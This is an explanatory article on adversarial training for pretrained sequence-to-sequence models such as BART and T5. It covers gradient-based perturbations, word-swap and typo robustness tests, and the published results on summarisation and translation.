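# Adversarial training of pretrained sequence-to-sequence models

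## Encoder-decoder models and adversarial training

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one text as input and generates another, such as a summary of an article or a translation of a sentence. Adversarial training makes small changes to the model's inputs, chosen to increase its error the most, and trains the model to give the same output as it did before the changes.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) give an example of the problem in *Precisely the Point*. They trained BART, a well-known encoder-decoder model, to summarise news, then gave it a report from XSum, a collection of news articles with short, heavily reworded summaries. In the report, police in North Yorkshire believed that an aeroplane had suffered engine failure, and a sergeant praised piloting skills that had resulted in no injuries. BART wrote that a light aircraft had crashed into a field and that nobody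 was hurt. When the researchers changed "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" and "injuries" to "accident", BART wrote that two aeroplanes had crashed and that one of them had landed safely on its roof.

Wu and colleagues regard the two changes as preserving the meaning. That is a bit generous, since the plural "aeroplanes" in the altered text gives some support for a second aircraft, though nothing there supports the landing on the roof. They then measured the same weakness in BART on three tasks and developed a training method, AdvSeq, to counter it. Their work is still the fullest study of adversarial training on a pretrained encoder-decoder model.

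### What the encoder and the decoder do

Most such models follow the Transformer design, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for translation. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The encoder turns the input's embeddings into a new sequence of vectors, each of which depends on the whole input. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the output tokens so far.

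In the notation of Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, the probability of a whole output is a product over its tokens:

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x};\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(y_j\mid z_{\le j},\mathbf{h};\theta)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input text, $\mathbf{y}=y_1,\dots,y_J$ is the output, $\mathbf{h}$ is the encoder's vectors, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The decoder input $\mathbf{z}$ is $\mathbf{y}$ shifted one position to the right, with a start marker in front.

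At inference, $\mathbf{z}$ consists of tokens the model has already produced. In training, it comes from the reference text, which is usually called teacher forcing. Since the whole reference is available from the start, the model can make all its next-token predictions for a sequence in one pass, as *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains. Without the shift, the decoder's input would contain the token it must predict, and the decoder could learn simply to copy that token, as Gao and Cheng (2024) point out in *Transformer in Touch*. A mask inside the decoder hides all later positions for the same reason.

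In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) illustrate their model, T5, with the translation of "That is good." into German as "Das ist gut." The third column below adds an invented disturbance that replaces "Das" ("that") with "Dies" ("this").

| Position | Decoder input | Perturbed decoder input | Token to predict |
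|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | Das |
| 2 | Das | Dies | ist |
| 3 | ist | ist | gut |
| 4 | gut | gut | . |
| 5 | . | . | end marker |

In papers on this subject, the common phrases "perturbing the output" and "perturbing the target side" refer to the change from the second column to the third. The last column, which the training loss compares with the model's predictions, stays the same. This perturbation prepares the decoder for deployment, when it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including mistakes. Cheng and colleagues argue that a perturbed input sentence tends to cause such mistakes, which then accumulate as the translation goes on, so the decoder should encounter some of them in training.

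The standard training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL),

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log P(y_j\mid z_{\le j},\mathbf{h};\theta),$$

which adds a penalty for every reference token. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Nothing in this sum concerns neighbouring inputs. A model can have a very low loss on the article with "aeroplane" and behave badly on the one with "aeroplanes", as long as the training data hold nothing similar.

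### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BART and T5 are both pretrained and then fine-tuned. Pretraining needs no human labels because the model learns to restore text that has been automatically corrupted. To pretrain BART, Lewis et al. (2019) shuffled the sentences of each document and replaced each selected span of words with a single mask token, so the model also had to predict how many words were missing. They masked 30% of the tokens for the large model. The encoder received the corrupted document, and the decoder learned to reproduce the original by minimizing the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

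T5 uses a variant of the exercise that takes less compute because the decoder writes only the missing parts. For example, the procedure removes "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" and leaves a numbered placeholder in each gap. The decoder then produces the two missing pieces, each with its placeholder.

The model is then fine-tuned with the same loss on clean examples of one task, such as articles paired with their summaries. Pretraining makes a large difference to the result. Raffel and colleagues found that a model answered 81% of questions exactly right on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with pretraining and about 50% without it.

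A model pretrained to repair damaged text can still fail when two words are changed. One plausible reason is that a mask token marks where the damage is, whereas "accident" in place of "injuries" is an ordinary word in an ordinary position. The damage in pretraining is also random, and the encoder is then fine-tuned on undamaged documents.

Most open-weight language models are now decoder-only, but according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026), encoder-decoders remain competitive where the output is a constrained rewrite of the input, as in summarisation, translation and grammatical correction. New encoder-decoders still appear, including the open models in *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan et al., 2025), which take images as well as text, and a speech recogniser from Cohere (2026).

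Work on these models often uses two scores, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. BLEU is the share of the output's words and short phrases that also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary in single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts (ROUGE-L). Neither measures factual accuracy, so a summary that wrongly reports two crashed aeroplanes can still share a fair number of words with a correct one.

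### Finding the worst small change

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The same computation can continue back to the input to give the gradient with respect to the input as well. For an image, this gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss fastest.

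Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every number in the input by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model with weights $w$ to explain why such small changes are enough. Changing the input by $\eta$ shifts the model's response by $w^{\top}\eta$. If each of the $n$ numbers in the input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the total shift is $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with $n$, even though no number changes by more than $\epsilon$. Neural networks behave linearly enough for the method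 to work on them too. With $\epsilon=0.25$ and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. Random noise does far less harm because its effects on the response largely cancel out.

Training against such changes has a general form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a min-max problem:

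$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss on a given example. The outer problem is to find parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data $\mathcal{D}$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations allowed to the adversary, usually all those with norm at most $\epsilon$. The maximum norm, common for images, limits the change to each pixel separately. A Euclidean norm limits the total size of the change, so a large shift in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Without a bound, the adversary could replace the input with something entirely different, and the original answer would no longer be right.

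Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. FGSM is a one-step approximation. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step version, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

If a step takes the point outside the allowed region around $x$, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest point inside. The method is called projected gradient descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which means it increases the loss itself. The model then trains on the final $x^{t}$ as if it were a normal example. The next batch begins with a new search, because the parameters have changed and the old perturbation may no longer be the worst one.

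To test this approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that an attacker who has only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from image classifiers, so it does not establish how the loss of a summarisation model behaves. Each additional step also requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Wu and colleagues chose a single step for AdvSeq.

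### Why text is harder than images

An image is a grid of numbers, and people may not notice a small change to all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's classification of a photograph with $\epsilon=0.007$, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store. Text cannot be changed by such small amounts. No word lies 0.7% of the way from "aeroplane" to "helicopter", so a small step along a gradient pointing from one to the other does not produce a word.

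Readers also notice a changed word. In Cheng and colleagues' opening example, "she" replaces "he" in a Chinese sentence about a disabled man, and a translation model that handled the original correctly produces "one of her handicapped people". The change affects few characters but alters who the sentence is about. Bounding the norm of a perturbation works reasonably well for keeping the correct answer the same with images, but with words someone has to argue that the meaning survived, and that argument can fail.

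Researchers have two ways to work around the discreteness of text, and AdvSeq uses both. They can perturb the embeddings, which are continuous, instead of the words, or they can use the gradient to guide the choice of a real replacement word.

### Two aims with the same machinery

People use adversarial training to make a model withstand altered input or to improve its performance on ordinary input. In the second case, the perturbations serve as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Goodfellow and colleagues reported both kinds of gain. Adversarial training cut the error on digits altered by FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14% on clean digits, but with adversarial training its error averaged 0.78%.

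Early work on text separated the two aims of adversarial training, defending against attacks and improving accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed word embeddings to improve a classifier. They said they did not intend this as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. On the IMDB film reviews, a variant of the method that compares the model's predictions before and after the perturbation reduced the error from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random perturbations did worse than every adversarial version, so the gain did not come from noise alone.

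That comparison rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree. If a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on clean input, and 0.5 each on perturbed input, the divergence is about 0.37. In the opposite direction it is about 0.51, so the order matters. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH*, write the resulting objective as

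$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i,\theta)\,\|\,f(x_i+\delta_i,\theta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss on clean data, $f$ the model's predicted distribution and $\lambda$ the weight of the extra term. The min-max structure is the same as before. But the clean loss keeps its own place, and the adversary now looks for the input on which the prediction changes most, whether or not the prediction was right to begin with.

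Zuo and colleagues use the term adversarial training for defence against attacks and adversarial regularisation for making predictions smoother. They note that researchers usually treat the two goals as mutually exclusive, but their own results fit that division poorly. They aimed to improve translation and language understanding on clean data and used perturbations they considered weak, yet their models were at least as robust as those from conventional methods.

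AdvSeq claims both benefits, which need different evidence. A higher ROUGE score on unmodified XSum articles supports the regularisation claim but does not show how the model would handle "aeroplanes". Miyato and colleagues' objection to calling the method a defence applies only to the part of AdvSeq that perturbs embeddings, because the part that swaps words produces text that a person could send to the model.

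## How sensitive the models are to small input changes

A model should sometimes change its output when one word of its input changes. If "he's very friendly" becomes "he's very adversarial", a good translation has to change too. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses this pair to argue that an attack should count only if it preserves the meaning of the source and destroys the meaning of the output.

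Earlier attacks often met only the second condition. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacked summarisers built from LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Changing two or three words per sentence produced a summary that differed from the original summary at every word position in 84% to 86% of cases. But one of the paper's examples replaces "asia" with "lynn" in a sentence about Asia's leaders, and another replaces the verb "ordered" with "jean-sebastien". The main check on meaning was a sentiment classifier, whose output changed for only 2.2% of the altered sentences. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because a sentence can lose its verb without becoming more positive or negative.

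### Measuring the damage

Michel and colleagues score the two conditions separately. A source similarity $s_{\text{src}}(x,\hat{x})$, between 0 and 1, compares the original sentence $x$ with the changed sentence $\hat{x}$. A target similarity $s_{\text{tgt}}$ compares a translation with the reference $y$. If the model translates $x$ as $y_M$ and $\hat{x}$ as $\hat{y}_M$, the relative score decrease is

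$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)-s_{\text{tgt}}(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)}\right)$$

Dividing by the original score allows comparisons between languages. Translations from French into English usually score higher than translations from Czech, so their scores can also drop by more. The researchers add $s_{\text{src}}$ and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ to get a single measure of an attack's success. If the sum is above 1, the attack has destroyed more of the output's meaning than of the source's.

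Wu and colleagues use the same fraction for BART, without the floor at zero. When they attacked its summaries of XSum articles, the average ROUGE-L score fell from 35.96 to 32.83:

$$d=\frac{35.96-32.83}{35.96}=\frac{3.13}{35.96}\approx 0.087$$

So BART lost about 8.7% of its score.

The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences from 0 (unrelated or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well formed). BLEU had a correlation of 0.42 with these ratings. Of the three automatic scores they tried, chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words, had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.59.

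They then used chrF to compare several attacks that each replaced three words per sentence. One chose replacements only from the ten nearest neighbours of the original word in the embedding space, and another swapped letters inside the word. On a French-English Transformer, the letter swaps kept a source similarity of 0.88 and lowered the output score by a fraction of 0.18, for a total of 1.06. The nearest-neighbour attack had values of 0.77 and 0.19, for a total of about 0.95, and its total stayed below 1 on every model and language pair.

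The comparison is slightly biased against the neighbours, because a perfect synonym may share few characters with the word it replaces. Still, some neighbours are plainly bad replacements, such as "interrogez" ("interrogate") for "pourquoi" ("why") in one example. The attack on BART also draws its replacements from the ten nearest neighbours.

### The test attack on BART

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BART on each task and then ran a search on the test examples that needs no gradients:

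1. BART writes an output for the original input, and the search computes its BLEU score against the reference. Examples with a score below 0.5 drop out.
2. The search deletes each input word $w_i$ in turn and measures how much the model's score for the reference text falls, $s_i=f_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)-f_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x\setminus w_i)$. This score reflects how likely the model finds the reference. The words whose deletion costs the most go to the front of the queue.
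3. For the first word in the queue, the search tries the ten nearest neighbours one at a time, and BART writes a complete new output for each.
4. The search keeps the first neighbour that lowers BLEU and moves on to the next word. If none of the ten does, the original word stays.
5. The search ends when BLEU reaches zero, when the edit distance from the original exceeds 30, or when no words remain. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions between two texts, here apparently counted in characters.

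This can take hundreds of generations for one article, so it suits a one-off test better than training. During training, AdvSeq uses gradients to choose its swaps.

The test used 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. XSum is the news collection that the aeroplane example came from. WIKIPERSON pairs tables of facts about a person with short biographies. Dialogue NLI contains conversations and statements about the speaker, and the model has to produce the next reply.

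| Task | Measure | Original input | Changed input | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | ROUGE-L | 35.96 | 32.83 | −8.7% |
| XSum | FactCC | 16.74 | 14.18 | −15.3% |
| XSum | QuestEval | 43.46 | 41.20 | −5.2% |
| WIKIPERSON | PARENT precision | 57.61 | 54.01 | −6.2% |
| WIKIPERSON | PARENT recall | 97.54 | 93.17 | −4.5% |
| WIKIPERSON | PARENT F1 | 71.56 | 67.19 | −6.1% |
| Dialogue NLI | Perplexity of the reference reply | 10.30 | 12.01 | +16.6% |
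| Dialogue NLI | Perplexity of consistent replies | 22.08 | 22.75 | +3.0% |
| Dialogue NLI | Hit@1 | 37.64 | 35.62 | −5.4% |

FactCC uses a classifier to estimate whether a summary is faithful to its article, and QuestEval does so by generating and answering questions. PARENT compares a biography with both the table and the reference text. Its precision is the share of the biography that these sources support, and its recall is the share of the sources' content that the biography mentions. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so higher perplexity on a good reply is worse. Hit@1 is how often the candidate reply with the lowest perplexity is consistent with the conversation.

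Every measure in the table got worse, though the percentages exaggerate some of the differences. FactCC had the largest relative fall among the summary scores because it started so low, but it lost only 2.56 points, fewer than ROUGE-L. Hit@1 was poor even before the attack. BART scored 38%, whereas a random choice would be right half the time because each conversation comes with ten consistent replies and ten contradictory ones.

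The last column applies the formula to the two scores beside it, and the results do not always match the published percentages. Wu and colleagues give the fall in QuestEval as 5.67% in their text but 5.20% in their table, and the scores support 5.20%. Their text also gives 5.67% for the perplexity of consistent replies, where the table has 2.95%. The table's figure for Hit@1 is 5.67%, so that number was probably copied into the wrong places. These discrepancies do not change the direction of the results.

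### How much of the drop is error

A more serious problem is that the search keeps swaps that move the output away from a fixed reference, without checking whether they change the meaning. If it changes a name and BART correctly copies the new one, BLEU falls and the search keeps the swap. ROUGE-L is therefore almost certain to fall somewhat, because it measures overlap with the same reference. FactCC and QuestEval are better evidence because they compare the new summary with the changed article, so correctly following the altered text should not lower the scores. They also fell, by 2.56 and 2.26 points respectively.

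Wu and colleagues checked the XSum articles afterwards, using a classifier trained on textual entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another) to judge whether the changed sentences were still consistent with the originals. The score was 83.6 out of 100. If that is the share of cases that passed, about one in six failed. Adding 0.836 to the ROUGE-L loss of 0.087 gives 0.92, below the threshold of 1 that Michel and colleagues set for a successful attack. Using the FactCC loss instead gives 0.99. These sums are rough, since entailment and ROUGE-L are on different scales, but they don't clearly show that the attack damages the output more than the input.

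There is no entailment score for WIKIPERSON. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to alter a table of facts without changing its meaning, as their published examples show. In one, the search turned Adam Darski, born on 10 June 1977 and a member of the band Behemoth, into Damien Darski, born on 10 April 1977 and a member of Dream. BART wrote that Damien Darski was born on 10 April and sang for Dream. This is correct for the altered table but no longer matches the reference, so the PARENT score can fall. In another example, the altered table gives a diplomat's occupation as "Albright" and his date of death as "25 Ninth 1923", and it is hard to say what a correct biography would be.

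BART invented facts in the same cases with and without the attack, so the attack did not create the problem. From the original table, it wrote that Darski's father had helped to found Behemoth in the early 2000s, which the table does not support. For the diplomat, it made up a birthplace in Paris from the original table, and a birthplace in Rio de Janeiro and a university education from the changed one. The attack may have made the second biography worse.

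Some failures satisfy the criterion or come close. One XSum article reports the opening of an internet court in Hangzhou, China. The search removed "Hangzhou" from the court's name, changed "trial" to "experiment" and changed "people" to "public". The article still mentioned legal agents in Hangzhou and Beijing, but BART placed the court in South Korea. The weakness is therefore real, but the percentages in the table are better read as an upper estimate of the errors this search caused, because they also include correct responses to changed facts.

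### Newer translation models and typing errors

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that some models newer than BART, which dates from 2019, cope much better with many kinds of noise. They used a simpler test than an adversarial search, adding typing errors to between 10% and 100% of the words in the English, French, German, Portuguese and Korean versions of FLORES-200, a standard translation test set. Each error swapped two adjacent letters, dropped a letter, doubled a letter, or replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key. Readers can usually still tell which word was meant, at least when errors are sparse, so the correct translation stays the same.

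They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality, and gave it the clean source sentence so that the errors could not confuse the scorer. For each model they then fitted a straight line to the loss in COMET as the share of damaged words increased. The slope is roughly how many points the model would lose if every word contained an error. The results from English to French were:

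| Model | Clean COMET | Swapped letters | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (233 million parameters) | 87.74 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion) | 88.11 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower (7 billion) | 88.79 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (size unknown) | 88.83 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

On clean text, the four models score within about one point of each other. With letters swapped in every word, OPUS loses around 71 points and GPT-3.5 loses between 4 and 5. OPUS is a conventional encoder-decoder trained for one language pair, NLLB is an encoder-decoder that covers 202 languages, and Tower is an open language model adapted for translation. None of the open models was trained specifically for robustness. NLLB's results suggest that the encoder-decoder design is not the cause of OPUS's fragility.

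It is unclear why NLLB was less fragile than OPUS. Neither size nor training on many languages seems to explain the difference alone. M2M, a multilingual encoder-decoder with 1.2 billion parameters, was nearly as fragile as OPUS, while a version of NLLB of about the same size behaved much like the 3.3-billion-parameter version. Tokenisation may contribute. OPUS split a clean English word into 1.25 tokens on average and a word with a wrong-key typo into 2.71, while NLLB went from 1.40 to 2.20. Misspelt words therefore differed more from normal input for OPUS than for NLLB.

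Peters and Martins also tested social media text, using posts that people had cleaned by hand. Only about 7% of the words in the English posts needed correcting. Using the original posts instead of the cleaned ones lowered the estimated quality of German translations by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. The order is the same as for most of the artificial errors, so the improvement in robustness also holds for naturally occurring errors. For the weaker models, a separate spelling corrector can close much of the gap. On heavily damaged English text, a corrector built from mT5, a multilingual version of T5, raised the COMET score of OPUS's French translations by more than 40 points. It slightly worsened the translations from GPT-3.5, which had little room to improve.

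"More robust" does not mean immune. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open decoder-only models in 12 languages. Their program imitates a typist: it uses the keyboard layout of each language, makes more mistakes in long words, and swaps adjacent letters only if different hands type them. It leaves numbers alone, since a typo there could change the answer to a mathematical problem. With the number of errors set to 10% of the number of words, the instruction-tuned models lost the following shares of their average score across understanding, mathematics and translation tasks:

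| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost less performance when the input changed slightly, but Qwen showed no such trend. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text without making the models more robust.

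Much of the difference between these losses and the smaller ones in the translation test comes from the tasks. On the fitted lines for swapped letters, errors in 10% of the words would lower COMET scores from their clean values by about 8% for OPUS, 2.5% for NLLB and 0.5% for GPT-3.5. Zhao and colleagues included multi-step mathematics, where the losses were especially large, while performance at judging whether one sentence follows from another was fairly robust. Within translation, errors did less harm when models translated from English than into English, which fits the idea that models cope best with typos in the languages they have seen most.

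### Grammatical errors and rewording

A typo usually produces a non-word, which can signal an error to the model, but the swaps that misled BART were mostly ordinary words. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*. They put a single wrong article, preposition or noun number into sentences from the European Parliament and tested four encoder-decoder translators, including NLLB and mBART, a multilingual relative of BART.

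From English to Spanish, one error in the input lowered the unmodified models' COMET scores by 0.66 to 1.36 points, from starting scores of 76 to 79. The largest loss in any direction was 2.98 points, for M2M on French sentences with a wrong preposition. Some of that loss may again come from the model correctly translating the changed sentence, because changing "to" into "from" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

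BLEU fell further when a search chose the errors. The researchers ran Morpheus, an attack that changes the inflections of nouns, verbs and adjectives one after another to lower BLEU. It lowered the unmodified models' scores by 2.6 to 5.1 points. For mBART from English to Spanish, the loss was 3.7 points, compared with about 0.8 for a single random error. Morpheus can change several words in a sentence, so the larger loss is not due to its choice of errors alone, but random errors clearly understate the damage a search can do.

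Issam and colleagues also looked for where the models recover from an error by comparing the encoder's vectors for a wrong word with those for the correct one, layer by layer. For articles and noun number, the vectors generally moved closer together in later layers, partly because the surrounding words were the same. The encoder therefore removes some of the difference before the decoder uses its output. For prepositions, the gap narrowed and then widened again. Preposition errors also tended to cause the largest losses in translation quality.

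*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small edit, from spelling mistakes to negation and dialect. People then checked whether each edit had changed the correct answer. If it had, the model had to change its answer too. This avoids the problem with Damien Darski, but it is much easier to do when the answer is a label than when it is a whole biography that someone would have to rewrite.

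Their score counts how often a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the model is correct on the original example and 0 otherwise, and $m_i$ is the same for the edited example. Improvements count as instability because a model that is right under only one wording is relying on that wording. With about 100 examples for each kind of edit, differences of a few points mean little.

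T5 was one of the models tested, but it used a classification layer instead of generating text, so the results show how it classifies changed sentences, not what it would generate. Its average $U$ was 8.3 for finding names in text and 11.9 for identifying whom a pronoun refers to. On the pronoun task, punctuation changes affected 1% of its answers and spelling mistakes 7%, but changing active sentences to passive affected 41%. The change to passive affected only 9.5% of GPT-5's answers, but negation affected 22%, close to T5's 24.5%.

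Across most of the tasks, fluent edits did more harm than spelling mistakes. Increasing model size helped mainly with spelling mistakes. On school mathematics problems, going from the 8-billion-parameter to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reduced the effect of spelling mistakes from 10% to 2%, but reduced the effect of negation only from 22% to 18%. The progress that Peters and Martins measured on typing errors may therefore not carry over to correctly spelled edits, such as replacing "injuries" with "accident" in an article.

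## Perturbing the embeddings of the input and the output

Perturbing the embeddings takes much less computation than the word-by-word search that exposed BART's failures, because one backward pass gives, for all the tokens at once, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Miyato and colleagues developed this method for an LSTM text classifier. Later methods for encoder-decoders, including AdvGrad (the part of AdvSeq that perturbs embeddings), use it with small changes.

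They join the embeddings of a text's words into one long vector $\mathbf{s}$ and compute the gradient of the loss, $\mathbf{g}=\nabla_{\mathbf{s}}L$. A small perturbation $\mathbf{r}$ changes the loss by about $\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{r}=\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors. If $\mathbf{r}$ can be at most $\epsilon$ long, the largest rise comes from pointing it along the gradient and using the full length:

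$$\mathbf{r}=\epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|_2}$$

The classifier then trains on both $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}$. The perturbation $\mathbf{r}$ is a constant in this update, so no gradient flows back through its calculation.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a text has one word, its embedding has two numbers, and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the perturbation is $0.2\times(3/5,\,4/5)=(0.12,\,0.16)$. To a first approximation, the loss rises by $3\times0.12+4\times0.16=1.0$.

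A random perturbation of the same length could change the loss by anything from −1.0 to +1.0. For example, (0.16, −0.12) is at right angles to the gradient and has no first-order effect. The change averages zero over all directions, and its typical size (the root mean square) is 0.71.

The fast gradient sign method would move both numbers by the same amount. At length 0.2, its perturbation is about (0.141, 0.141) and raises the loss by 0.99, only slightly less than a perturbation of the same length along the gradient. The gap is larger when the gradient is concentrated in a few numbers. This is a concern with text, where a few words may matter much more than the rest and the sign method would still move all of them equally.

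The two-dimensional example overstates the effect of random noise. The typical effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so with 1,024 dimensions and a gradient of the same length it would be 0.03 instead of 0.71. Miyato and colleagues use this argument against the common idea that adversarial training is equivalent to training on noisy examples. On the IMDB film reviews, random noise reduced their classifier's error only from 7.39% to 7.20%, while perturbations along the gradient reduced it to 6.21%.

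The effect of $\epsilon$ depends on the size of the embeddings, so a model could make a fixed $\epsilon$ harmless by learning very large ones. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings so that each dimension had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training text. At that scale, an embedding of 256 numbers has a length of about 16, and the embeddings of an average film review (239 words), joined into one vector, have a length of about 250. An $\epsilon$ of 5, which worked well for them, is about 2% of that length.

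*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) dropped the rescaling when perturbing the embeddings of pretrained classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa. Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained model only slightly, so the embeddings probably have less room to grow. But without a common scale, $\epsilon$ values from different papers are not directly comparable.

### From classifiers to translation

An encoder-decoder has a second set of embeddings to perturb, those of the decoder input. Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019), in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, tested perturbations on either side and on both. If $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th token of the source sentence and $\mathbf{b}_j$ the gradient for the $j$-th token of the decoder input, their perturbations are

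$$\mathbf{r}_i=\epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{a}_i}{\|\mathbf{a}\|_2},\qquad \mathbf{r}'_j=\epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{b}_j}{\|\mathbf{b}\|_2},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ join the gradients of all the tokens on one side. So $\epsilon$ limits the total change to a sentence, and each token gets a share of it in proportion to its own gradient.

Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, retested the method but wrote the formula differently, dividing each token's gradient by its own norm:

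$$\mathbf{r}_i=\epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{a}_i}{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|_2}$$

The 2021 formula moves every token by the full $\epsilon$, however little the token affects the loss. For two tokens with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) and an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the 2019 formula moves them by 0.199 and 0.020, while the 2021 formula moves both by 0.2. In a sentence of 25 tokens, the 2021 formula makes the total perturbation five times as long.

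It isn't clear which version produced the 2019 results. Kiyono co-wrote both papers, and Takase and Kiyono thank Sato for sharing his code, so the per-token formula may well describe the software more accurately.

Sato and colleagues trained LSTM and Transformer translation models from scratch on about 189,000 English-German sentence pairs from transcribed talks, with $\epsilon=1$. They compared two losses, using each both to find the perturbation and to train on it. Adversarial training (AdvT) uses the NLL of the reference translation, and virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the KL divergence between the predictions on clean and perturbed embeddings. The table gives English-to-German BLEU scores on the 2013 and 2014 test sets, averaged over five models.

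| Model and loss | No perturbation | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, AdvT | 27.73 / 23.98 | 28.73 / 24.90 | 27.44 / 23.71 | 28.47 / 24.78 |
| LSTM, VAT | 27.73 / 23.98 | 29.03 / 24.75 | 27.49 / 23.20 | 29.47 / 24.92 |
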